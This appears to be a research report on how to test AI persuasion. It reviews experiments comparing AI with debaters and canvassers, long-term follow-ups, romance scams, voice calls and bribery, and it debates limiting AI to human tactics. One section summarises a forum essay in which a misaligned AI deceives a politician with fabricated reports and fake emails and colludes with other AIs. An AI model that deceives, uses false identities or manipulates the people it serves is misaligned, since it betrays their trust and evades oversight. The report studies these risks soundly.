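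Debaters train to win arguments, a somewhat different skill from persuading strangers, which the canvassers in the third experiment do for a living. Half of the canvassers had held about 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, slightly less than the selected laypeople, but they may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type and argue about policy positions that debaters had picked.

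The fourth experiment gave canvassers a task closer to their job, raising money for charity. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants talked with a canvasser, the AI or a neutral chatbot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* called getting people to donate arguably a more demanding test than changing their opinions.

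| Persuader | Extra donation per person, compared with a neutral chat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI raised more than three times as much as the canvassers, though that ratio is rough because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. The gap of 14.7p is more precise (11.3p to 18.1p). More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

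Giving away pennies from a £1 bonus is very different from making a real donation. AppcoUK's donors had given about £36.50 each on average, from their own money. Someone who happily gives away 80p they received a minute ago might not hand over their bank details.

The donation experiment had no slowed AI, so it can't show whether throughput was responsible. The opinion experiments don't justify assuming that it was, because the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had different instructions in the donation experiment. It was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found this effective for getting people to act and conversations packed with information less effective for that purpose.

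Participants' impressions don't identify the cause either. The researchers asked about seven possible reasons for giving, such as having a specific plan to donate or expecting to regret not doing so, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. People who have just been generous may rate everything about the conversation more highly. A tester would have to slow the savings chatbot down and count the accounts it sells to learn whether its pace affects sales.

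### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same policy positions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. The plans the researchers registered before the experiments did not include this follow-up.

| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up |
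|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Most but not all of the AI's effect had disappeared, and its lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the participants donated.

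A test that measures opinions straight after the chat can therefore make the AI's advantage look several times larger than it will be by the following year. How much this matters depends on the threat model. An advantage of two points matters little if a campaign talks to voters in January about an election in November. But a customer who signs up for the two-year savings account during the chat has locked her money away, even if she changes her mind by the autumn.

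The follow-up also offers some evidence on whether long, fast replies work by overwhelming people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that somebody who receives 294 words at once has less chance to think of objections, and that opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner. If the AI persuaded people by overwhelming them, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, but the AI kept about 14% of its original effect and the humans kept about 5%. However, the human effect at follow-up could easily have been zero or twice as large as the estimate, so these percentages are too uncertain to rule out that some participants were overwhelmed.

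## What a single text conversation leaves out

Testers who slow the AI down usually still have one AI hold one short text chat with a stranger. This design is cheap and makes random assignment easy. But a fraudster selling a fake savings account could also show the customer made-up reviews from other savers, phone her, and keep in touch for a month.

The table lists seven things the common design leaves out. People can already do all of them, so AI would mostly change how much they cost and how often they happen.

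| Left out | How people do it already | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Several identities | A company pays people to write reviews under invented names | One model can play hundreds of characters and keep their stories consistent |
| Messages through other people | A lobbyist briefs an adviser, who briefs the minister | A chatbot can brief everyone around the minister separately |
| Control over what the target reads | A secretary decides which letters reach the director | An assistant can filter or summarise nearly everything someone reads |
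| Voice and video | Salespeople telephone customers and visit them | Synthetic voices make calls cheap and can imitate a relative |
| Long relationships | Romance fraudsters write to victims for weeks | One system can keep up thousands of relationships |
| Influence on groups | A few determined members sway a meeting | AI agents can outnumber the people in an online group |
| Threats and payments | Criminals blackmail people, and companies bribe officials | An AI could search someone's messages for secrets, though bribes still need money |

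### Several identities and groups

A customer will probably take a savings account more seriously if three people praise it than if only one does, and a fraudster could have the chatbot play all three.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested part of this idea with two AIs. One tried to change participants' attitudes to eating habits, while the other played a fellow listener. In the versions that began with an icebreaker, attitudes changed 0.625 points more on the study's scale when the second AI gave in than when it held out. Compared with having no second AI, one that gave in did not significantly increase the effect, while one that held out reduced it by 0.358 points. The second AI's resistance therefore seems to have mattered more than its agreement.

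The savings test could use the design from *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which put each of 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Participants gave their opinion before and after each of four rounds. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout; in another, two agreed and one disagreed. To learn whether the number of agents matters, a tester should also divide one agent's arguments among the three. Otherwise, the group might be more persuasive simply because it writes three times as much.

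People may also be less wary of AI when more of it is around. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents had to agree on a shared description. The people were less willing to adopt contributions from partners they took for AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. An AI label might therefore protect people less in a chat room full of AIs than in a conversation with one.

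An AI agent could also target one person who has a decision to make. For example, it might use several false identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code.

### Messages through other people and control over reading

The savings chatbot might persuade a customer's brother, who then recommends the account to her over dinner. She trusts him and may not know that a chatbot was involved. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 participants used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. An opinionated chatbot changed both their stance and how they communicated in the discussion, which is some evidence that a chatbot could influence someone in the brother's position. To test whether that influence reaches someone in the customer's position, the tester would also have to measure whether the other person's opinion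 changed.

If the brother just forwards something the chatbot wrote, the chatbot can't answer the customer's objections. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more in conversation than with a single written message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points more. The message alone had about 71% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.5. A chat test could overstate the effect of a forwarded message, unless the customer's trust in her brother makes up the difference.

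An AI can also influence people by controlling what they see. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants each chose a book. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored one, but the actual share ranged from 22.4% to 61.1% across the study's five conditions.

An assistant that summarises someone's email and news every morning can omit things for months, and the person has no record of what was left out. None of the experiments described here gave an AI that kind of control.

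### One false story from many sources

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, describes a scenario with several features that a single text conversation leaves out. In it, a busy politician has an AI that is usually right. When he ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

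The AI now tells the politician, falsely, that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. Over the next month, his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes a report with graphs that appear to show that the adviser's foreign policy advice was bad, and constituents email about an issue the adviser told him to ignore. The AI fabricated the think tank's report, and some of the emails are synthetic. When the politician asks for the evidence against the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

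The story is plausible because the sources look independent. Suppose the politician starts 5% confident that the accusation is true (odds of 1 to 19), and that each source is three times as likely to report it if it's true as if it's false.

One source: 3 to 19, or about 14%

Six independent sources: 3⁶ to 19 = 729 to 19, or about 97%

If all six reports come from the same AI, he has heard from only one source and should stay at about 14%. He ends up at 97% because he is wrong about where the reports came from. This can happen even if no single message is more persuasive than one in an ordinary chat test.

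Some steps in the argument have more support than others, and the essay openly assumes several of them.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Officials rely on AI for much of their work | Partly observed, for example in the Pentagon's January 2026 announcement that it would put Grok on its network |
| The AI is right so often that distrusting it is costly | A prediction about AI that beats people at every remote job |
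| The AI also influences the people around the politician | A prediction from wide use |
| The AI wants him to believe something false | An assumption, with sabotaged training or a power-seeking AI as possible causes |
| Developers cannot easily train this aim away | An assumption |
| Other AIs collude with it | An assumption, though the essay adds that honest AIs might not be in a position to expose the lie |
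| Nobody has put safeguards in place | An assumption |

The conclusion therefore depends on those assumptions, and is fairly modest even granting them. The essay predicts that such an AI could get people to do slightly crazy things, such as distrusting a loyal adviser, but not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. Its suggested safeguards include using AIs with conflicting goals to catch each other's lies and avoiding large shared memories across government.

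One commenter objects that human technical advisers already exaggerate threats and have political biases, and that democracies have survived them. The essay's author replies that human advisers have struggled to influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still did most of the important thinking. The commenter accepts that people would be tempted to defer to AIs this capable but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for it.

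The objection matters for testing because a chat with an unfamiliar chatbot measures almost none of this deference. To measure some of it, a tester could have the chatbot give participants good advice on 19 financial decisions and bad advice on the twentieth, while a second group gets the bad advice first. The difference in how often the two groups followed the bad advice would show how much the earlier good advice contributed.

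### Voice and video

Companies already use AI voices for persuasion on a large scale. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one, and statements did better than questions, but no voice was best everywhere. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes phone conversations in which AI agents tried to change the political views of 4,300 people. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, though female voices did worse when they took positions contrary to gender stereotypes.

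Both studies compared one voice with another, so they don't show whether a call is more persuasive than a text chat. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) compared speaking to an AI with making a short recording of one's own views. Its 616 UK participants rated whether feminism had gone too far on a scale from 0 to 10. Those assigned to the AI then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told some versions of the model to hold a position but told none of them to persuade.

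| GPT-4o's position | Shift compared with the control group, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| None assigned | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

On a 100-point scale, the first two effects would be roughly 10 and 4 points. The first is similar to results from text experiments, but the topic, instructions and control group differed. The experiment also had no text group, so it can't isolate the effect of the voice. The model argued less well for one side. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% when it took the other side, so testing only one side could easily give a misleading result.

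Speech may also reduce the AI's advantage in how much information it can deliver. GPT-4o and the participant together spoke about 1,300 words per conversation, while the AI that beat the elite debaters wrote about 1,900 by itself. Part of the difference comes from a limit the researchers put on GPT-4o's replies. But a listener can't skim a spoken answer, so a chatbot that relies on dozens of facts might do worse on the phone than in writing.

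Two small studies used both voice and text. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), voice and text each persuaded people more than control conversations did, but only 24 people used audio, and they could also read a transcript. *Future You* (2025) let people talk with a simulation of their future self by text, by voice or through an animated avatar. Persuasion scores did not differ significantly, but with 92 people in four groups, the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

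None of these experiments tested a live video call with a convincing imitation of a real person. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that scammers sometimes use deepfake tools or human stand-ins for their rare video calls.

### Contact that lasts for weeks

Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting, a scam in which the scammer befriends or courts a victim by text for weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom gangs had trafficked. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. Much of this work is scripted, so a language model could probably take it over.

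To test a model, the researchers had 22 people exchange messages with two partners for seven days. Participants believed both were human, but one was an AI. They trusted the AI more (p = 0.007) and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. Each participant had both kinds of partner, so the difference can't come from the AI being assigned more gullible people. Still, 22 people is a very small sample, and complying with a request in a study is much easier than handing over one's savings.

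In one study, three popular safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations they were given, mainly because friendly messages look harmless. A grader that looks for manipulative tactics one reply at a time could have the same problem.

Longer experiments have mostly measured people's attachment to the AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study that asked 981 people to talk with an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only if the conversations turned personal.

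*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. Attachment was highest at a moderate setting. Distress at the thought of separation rose by 1.92 percentage points a week across all versions, and faster with a relationship-seeking AI. Meanwhile, people's sense of connection and being understood fell by 1.70 points a week. A user could become more dependent on the savings chatbot while enjoying it less, and a satisfaction survey would not show the dependence.

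Dependence might also leave people with fewer friends to check a claim with. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But these users chose the app themselves, and people who were already withdrawing from their friends may have used it more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids that problem by randomly assigning people to three weeks of either the companion chatbot Replika or word games, but it was designed to study their social lives, not their opinions.

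Apart from the requests in the scam experiment, none of these studies tested whether an AI can use a long relationship to persuade someone of something else. We can make a rough guess at what repetition alone might do from the follow-up to the 2025 study of political issues. A month after one conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues had measured remained. Suppose the savings chatbot moves a customer by 10 points in each monthly chat, and 40% of her total shift remains by the next one.

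After two chats: 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14 points

After three chats: 10 + 0.4 × 14 = 15.6 points

After many chats: 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = about 16.7 points

A test with a single chat would measure 10 points. The real total could be lower if the customer got tired of the subject, or much higher if she came to trust the chatbot.

A short test can also miss the value of flattery. Frantzi and colleagues found that flattering or accommodating behaviour was not associated with opinion change in their ten-minute conversations, but people felt better about the conversation and rated the AI as more persuasive when it behaved this way. Those impressions may not matter much in one conversation, but they could affect whether a customer comes back next month.

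### Threats and payments

In June 2025, a writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, invited its users to try to persuade the writer to settle a bet as YES by the end of the month. The writer promised to try hard to settle it as NO. Users could use almost any tactic except violence or other crimes.

Some users threatened to leave bad ratings, and the writer publicly refused to negotiate. Donations to charity worked better, and the bet ended as YES. The donations came to about $4,000, though the writer guessed that half would have been given anyway. One user also sent long daily messages, partly written with AI, then met the writer in person and turned out to have a side bet with his son. The writer found this persuasive too, so we can't tell how much the donations achieved by themselves.

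The donations were payment, like a £50 bonus for new savers, even though they came with arguments. A real threat works similarly, by making refusal worse for the person threatened, while a bluff is deception.

Counting payment as persuasion can make a test's result several times larger. Suppose the savings test has four groups of 100 customers, and the table shows how many in each group open the account.

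| | Neutral chat | Sales chat |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 20 | 30 |
| £50 bonus | 45 | 60 |

The sales chat alone adds 10 customers, and the bonus alone adds 25. Together they add 40, five more than the sum, perhaps because the chatbot explains the bonus well. A tester who compared only the group that got both with the group that got neither would measure an effect of 40 percentage points and might credit all of it to the AI's persuasiveness.

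The right figure depends on the threat model. Someone who wants to know what the AI's words can do needs the 10. An anti-corruption agency worried about AI agents with money to spend needs the 40, since an official would face the words and the money together. In either case, human salespeople should have the same budget as the AI, or the £50 will account for part of the difference in their results.

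Manifold's users also competed with each other, because people who wanted a NO could make their own offers and threats. A test with one persuader leaves out this competition, so it could overstate how well a bribe works when a rival can pay more.

Blackmail is harder to test. Researchers can't threaten to reveal a volunteer's real secrets, but they could let the chatbot threaten to take back part of a bonus. That would show how people respond to the threat of losing a pound or two, which is probably a poor guide to how they'd respond if their job or marriage were at stake.

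## The case for and against limiting AI to human tactics

A tester who limits the AI to human tactics decides before the test begins that the AI may use a tactic only if a human persuader could use it too. "Could use" has three meanings, so the savings test could follow any of three rules.

| Meaning of "human-available" | Rule for the savings chatbot | What the chatbot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of tactic | It may do anything a salesperson would recognise and could copy | Phrases that work for no reason a person can see, if any exist |
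| Pace of one person | It may send about 55 words every 92 seconds | Long, immediate replies |
| Resources of an organisation | It may hold as many chats as a named organisation could staff | Any chats beyond that number |

A chatbot that sends ordinary sales talk faster than anyone can type follows one rule and breaks another. All three rules allow lying, blackmail and bribery, because people do all of these.

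Writers on AI persuasion seldom discuss the rule limiting AI to human tactics. They argue about related questions, such as whether ethical limits make tests unrealistic or whether AI can ever persuade better than people. Unattributed arguments below are this report's own.

### Limiting the kind of tactic

The best reason to accept a rule limiting AI to human tactics is that nobody has demonstrated a tactic that would break it. The models in the experiments so far used facts, flattery, guilt and false identities, all of which people used long before chatbots. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, whose writer invited Manifold's users to change the result of a bet, concludes that the most effective method is a believable bribe or blackmail threat. It predicts that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion because AI can find out everyone's secrets, fears and desires. Even in that forecast,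 the AI would be using a very old tactic with better research.

But few of the experiments gave a model much chance to find a new tactic. Hackenburg and colleagues told every model in their 2026 opinion experiments to provide information, and Akbulut and colleagues either listed tactics or banned deception. We learn little about what else a model could have done by watching it use facts when told to.

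The rule is also very hard to enforce. A tester can tell the savings chatbot not to flatter customers, but an instruction to avoid tactics unknown to people gives it nothing specific to avoid. The tester would have to look for new tactics in the transcripts afterwards, and these are the hardest to spot because nobody recognises them.

It may be easier to check whether people can reproduce the effect. The tester could show salespeople the chatbot's transcripts, then have the salespeople and the chatbot try to persuade new customers by email, with a day to write each message. If the salespeople did as well as the chatbot, the tester could fairly call its tactics human-available, even if nobody could name them. If they did much worse, the chatbot might be doing something they can't copy. Hackenburg and colleagues' coaching experiment covered about half of this test, since the debaters saw what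 the AI would have written but still had to type their own replies during a live chat.

Another argument for keeping to known tactics is that graders can recognise them. Akbulut and colleagues chose their eight tactics after consulting independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. With a fixed list, a developer can count the tactics before releasing a model and compare each version with the last. Akbulut and colleagues also thought the counts might help estimate a model's impact in advance, but they did not predict success consistently enough for that.

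The tester can let the savings chatbot try any tactic, including ones that aren't on the grader's list. The grader can mark the listed tactics, and comparison with the control group can reveal the effect of the rest. A test that confines the chatbot to the list would miss any new tactics it had learned in training.

### Limiting the pace

The argument for a pace limit is fairness, since a chat in which one side writes five times as much can't show who argues better. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes the experiment with the slowed AI as piling advantages on the debaters and handicaps on the AI until the two matched. That is roughly what happened, but the handicap was meant to show how much of the AI's lead came from throughput.

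Testers who worry that speed gives the AI an unfair advantage should probably also consider what people can do that the AI can't. A canvasser on a doorstep can smile, read a face and mention that she lives in the next street. The canvassers in the 2026 study could do none of this over text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

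Fairness matters less if the tester wants to know what will happen to customers. A bank that buys a fast chatbot has no reason to slow it down. Somebody running a covert influence operation has a reason to, because a forum member who answers every comment within a second with 300 words will soon look suspicious. Participants in the 2026 study rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human than the normal one. For an AI that has to pass as a person, a pace limit therefore makes the test more realistic.

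People who oppose the limit can also argue that an AI is more consistent than any person, since it never gets tired or has a bad day. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that their human persuaders became less effective over a run of conversations. The persuaders within each group also differed little from one another, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above the average of 8.3 would therefore move people by about 9.7 points, compared with around 13 for the AI. The researchers estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a newly recruited persuader from any of their groups would beat the AI. The AI's lead in these experiments can't have come mainly from people's bad days, because it also outperformed them when they did well.

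### Ethical review and present misuse

An ethics committee can assess a list of tactics more easily than a plan to try whatever works. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. An internal review board, chaired by independent academics, supervised their work, and participants had to complete a quiz after the debriefing to show they had understood it. A search for new tactics could also harm people outside the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from their 2026 study, partly because somebody could use transcripts labeled with their effects to train more persuasive models. A newly discovered tactic would create the same risk of misuse.

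These are good reasons to restrict an experiment, but they don't support restricting it to human tactics. That rule would allow blackmail, because humans can do it, yet no committee should let a chatbot blackmail volunteers with their real secrets. The rule would also forbid sending 300 accurate words in a second, which no typist can do but which does very little harm. A committee would do better to ask what participants could lose, what false beliefs they might leave with and how the researchers will correct those beliefs.

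Linch objects that ethical limits make tests less realistic, because AI persuasion in the cases people fear most "will almost certainly also be unethical and unfair". Linch cites the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment as unethical but closer to real conditions than a polite test. The objection is right about realism, and it is a good argument against treating the result of an ethically limited test as the most an AI could do. It isn't an argument against limiting AI to human tactics, since people also pose as victims and trauma counsellors, as the AI did in that experiment.

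Another argument for the limit is that today's misuse of AI mostly resembles what people did before AI. A test limited to familiar tactics would therefore cover much of that threat, including scripted romance scams.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an online forum, goes further and suggests that abilities no better than a gifted person's could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained enormous power with human abilities, so an AI could in principle help an ambitious person do the same. Most such people fail, but the AI could back many of them and drop those who made no progress. It could also wait for a crisis or help cause one. A friend who debated this with the writer reasonably objected that society isn't like software that works one minute and is hacked the next, because people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The writer answers that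 revolutions have happened anyway, and that people can partly engineer them.

The essay's examples are all people who succeeded, so they don't show how often such a plan would work. If the argument is right, a test that covers only human kinds of tactics would still cover something very dangerous. But no single person could coach a thousand would-be dictators at once, so a test that also limited the AI to a human's pace or resources would exclude what makes the plan plausible.

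### What a human tactic costs

The rule about resources depends on money. Suppose the bank wants 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes each, the median length in the 2026 opinion experiments, and pays its salespeople what the researchers paid professional canvassers.

10,000 × 14 ÷ 60 = about 2,333 hours

2,333 hours × £140 = about £327,000

AI developers usually charge by the token, a unit of text that averages roughly three quarters of an English word. They charge less for text the model reads than for text it writes. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

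- The chatbot sends seven replies of 294 words, or about 390 tokens each. That makes about 2,700 tokens per conversation, rounded up to 3,000.
- Before each reply, it rereads its instructions and the conversation so far. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and short messages from the customer, this comes to about 16,000 tokens, rounded up to 20,000.
- A million tokens cost £5 to read and £25 to write. These are illustrative prices for a leading model, not any developer's actual rates.

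Reading: 10,000 × 20,000 = 200 million tokens, or £1,000

Writing: 10,000 × 3,000 = 30 million tokens, or £750

The total is £1,750, or 17.5p per conversation. The next table compares this with what each group of people would cost at the 2026 study's rates. The table leaves out prizes, training, preparation, software and the staff who would supervise the chatbot.

| Persuader | Pay | Cost of 10,000 conversations | Conversations for £2,000 |
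|---|---|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour | £327,000 | 61 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus £8.50 per conversation | £155,000 | 129 |
| Selected laypeople | £24 an hour, plus £8 per conversation | £136,000 | 147 |
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour | £28,000 | 714 |
| AI | Token prices above | £1,750 | 11,400 |

The canvassers cost almost 190 times as much as the AI and the random laypeople only 16 times as much, so a headline about how cheap AI persuasion is can depend on whose wages the writer uses for comparison. If token prices were ten times higher, the AI would cost £17,500, still less than the laypeople. A salesperson handling three chats at once would narrow the gap further.

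The ratio also shrinks if somebody has to pay for the customers' attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so 2,333 hours of their time would cost £28,000 whoever did the persuading. This brings the total to about £30,000 for the AI and £56,000 for the random laypeople, which is less than twice as much. Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. They put AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Saving between a quarter and a half of its costs is useful to a campaign, but the difference is much smaller than the one between wages and token prices.

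### Whether a tactic is available to people who can't afford it

Suppose a lone fraudster has £2,000 to spend on friendly chats about savings. Anyone can hold such a chat, so the tactic is human-available in kind. But he could pay random laypeople to hold only 714 of these conversations, or pay for the AI to hold about 11,400. It seems wrong to call the other 10,700 conversations "available" to him without AI just because a bank could afford them.

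The rule about resources therefore needs to name a persuader and a budget. "Tactics available to people" is too vague to test, but a tester can work out "what this fraudster could do for £2,000 without AI". The tester should then give the AI the same £2,000 and let it spend the money in any way. AI lets the fraudster run a new kind of campaign, whereas for a bank with £327,000 to spend, it mainly makes an existing sales campaign cheaper.

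Scale can also improve the tactics themselves. Suppose the savings chatbot has two opening lines, and one sells the account to 10% of customers while the other sells it to 12%. The bank would need to try each line on about 3,800 customers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A salesperson who holds 40 chats a day would need about nine months, and by then the bank might have changed the interest rate. A chatbot that holds 10,000 chats a day would finish within a day and could test another pair of lines the next. Testing opening lines is a familiar tactic, and 250 salespeople who pooled their results could keep up with the chatbot, but one salesperson could not.

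Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but could also give more influence to companies, campaigns and governments that already have a lot. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could still influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For example, a model might refuse to make a charity's case even though the charity can afford the 17.5p per conversation.

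### Whether AI can persuade better than any person

If people already persuade about as well as anything can, limiting AI to human tactics loses very little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that some tasks, including persuasion, have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance affects the outcome so much that nobody can do much better than people already do. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes them as predicting that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

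*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says this prediction is already false or soon will be. It compares such confidence with that of the chess master David Levy, who predicted in 1996 that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue six games to zero. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. The reply also points out that people had reached only about 40% accuracy at predicting protein structures before an AI reached about 90%, so a long period without progress doesn't prove that people are near a limit.

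Chess is an imperfect comparison, because a chess program can play millions of practice games and get a definite result from each. An AI that practises persuasion needs a new person for each attempt, or a simulated one who may behave differently. The 2026 experiments give more direct evidence. The AI reached around 13 points with the same audience and issues on which elite debaters reached 8.3, so the debaters were not near a natural limit. The results at human pace fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, since the slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, though the slowed AI used a strategy chosen for a much faster pace.

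Their specific prediction still hasn't had a proper test. The debaters and canvassers were trained, but they worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared answers. Agreeing with a policy doesn't go against a person's self-interest the way handing a pension to a fraudster does, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild sacrifice. A better test would offer participants two invented funds with the same risk, one paying 4% and the other 2%. The AI and a team of three salespeople with a search engine and saved answers would each try to persuade participants to put their bonus in the 2% fund. The researchers could refund everyone afterwards.

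Another argument for a limit comes from evolution. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that persuading others has long helped people have children, so the human mind is probably much better optimised for persuasion than for mathematics. The commenter expects superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion, but is less sure because language models already write good legal arguments and replies on r/ChangeMyView. Someone else responds that the forum may attract people who expect careful debate, and that a cult leader needs a different skill.

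Evolution may also have made people hard to persuade. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that we shouldn't expect people to change their actions in important ways after short interactions with parties they don't trust. That seems plausible, and most experiments that succeeded in persuading people involved small stakes. But the argument applies only to short interactions with untrusted parties, not to a chatbot that has given a customer good advice every day for a year. People also evolved among speakers who talked at human speed, so any defences they evolved may not work well against dozens of claims in a few minutes.

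A commenter in the same thread suggests that an AI might become more persuasive than people if it could simulate a customer accurately enough to try many arguments on the simulation and use the best one on the real person. Another commenter doubts that words are enough, because the same sentence has a different effect when it comes from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI. Both could be right, since the method might find the best thing for a chatbot to say to the customer, and her brother might still be more persuasive.

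Linch thinks current AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, which Linch defines broadly to include building relationships, holding public attention and inventing ideologies. This is lower than the experiments alone would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world so far. An AI could easily beat canvassers in a 14-minute chat and still be much worse than a talented politician at building a movement. But weak effects so far are limited evidence about what AI could do, because they could also mean that few people have seriously tried.

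### Attention, prior beliefs and distrust

People who think fears about AI persuasion are exaggerated often point to obstacles that any persuader faces. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says getting someone's attention is harder. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubted that people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. They also cited theories of communication that propose a hard psychological limit on how far anyone can be persuaded.

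Attention can reduce the total effect enormously. Suppose the bank invites 10,000 customers to chat and 5% accept.

AI: 5% × 13 points = 0.65 points per customer invited

Elite debaters: 5% × 8.3 points = about 0.42 points per customer invited

Neither result would impress the bank's directors, but the AI's effect is still more than one and a half times as large. An obstacle that affects every persuader equally makes persuasion less important overall without making the AI any more like a person. If attention matters most, a test should probably let the AI compete for it too, by writing the invitations and choosing when to send them. Hackenburg and colleagues say in the 2026 study that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass campaigns. A chatbot that is only as persuasive as a salesperson but reaches 20 times as many customers would then be a bigger concern than one that is slightly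 more persuasive. It may not reach them, though, because messaging services and websites can require proof of identity.

Participants' prior beliefs seem to have hindered the AI less than they hindered the human persuaders. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among participants who began fairly opposed to the position (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable (at the 75th). Part of that difference may be because people who already agree have less room to move. The AI's lead was also slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0).

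Distrust might protect people if they began to reject arguments they recognised as an AI's. So far the evidence for this is weak, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that distrust could put people at a disadvantage. If the AI is usually right, a politician who checks everything it says will work more slowly than rivals who don't. This may be true of the very capable AIs the essay discusses, but a bank's customer today loses almost nothing by closing the chat window.

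### Choosing the limit to fit the question

A limit to human tactics makes most sense when the question is whether AI could replace a human persuader. For example, a bank testing a savings chatbot should hold it to the rules its salespeople follow. If they may not lie to customers or threaten them, the chatbot may not either, and if they work by text, it should too. The bank then learns whether the chatbot can do the job as it exists now. The test should limit the chatbot's pace only if the job does, because otherwise the bank would be testing a slower product than the one it plans to use.

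Limiting an AI to human tactics is a mistake when the test is meant to find the most the system could do. Such a test should allow unfamiliar tactics, full speed, as many simultaneous chats as the system can manage, and training on what has worked before. Ethical review will still rule out some tactics, such as real blackmail, and the tester should name them in the results so that nobody assumes the system can't use them.

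The table sets out the limits that suit these two questions and three others.

| Question | Kind of tactic | Pace | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI replace a salesperson? | What the job allows | Only if the job imposes one | The bank's current sales budget |
| Does AI win because it writes more and faster? | The same for both sides | Human pace in one group, unlimited in another | The same number of chats per persuader |
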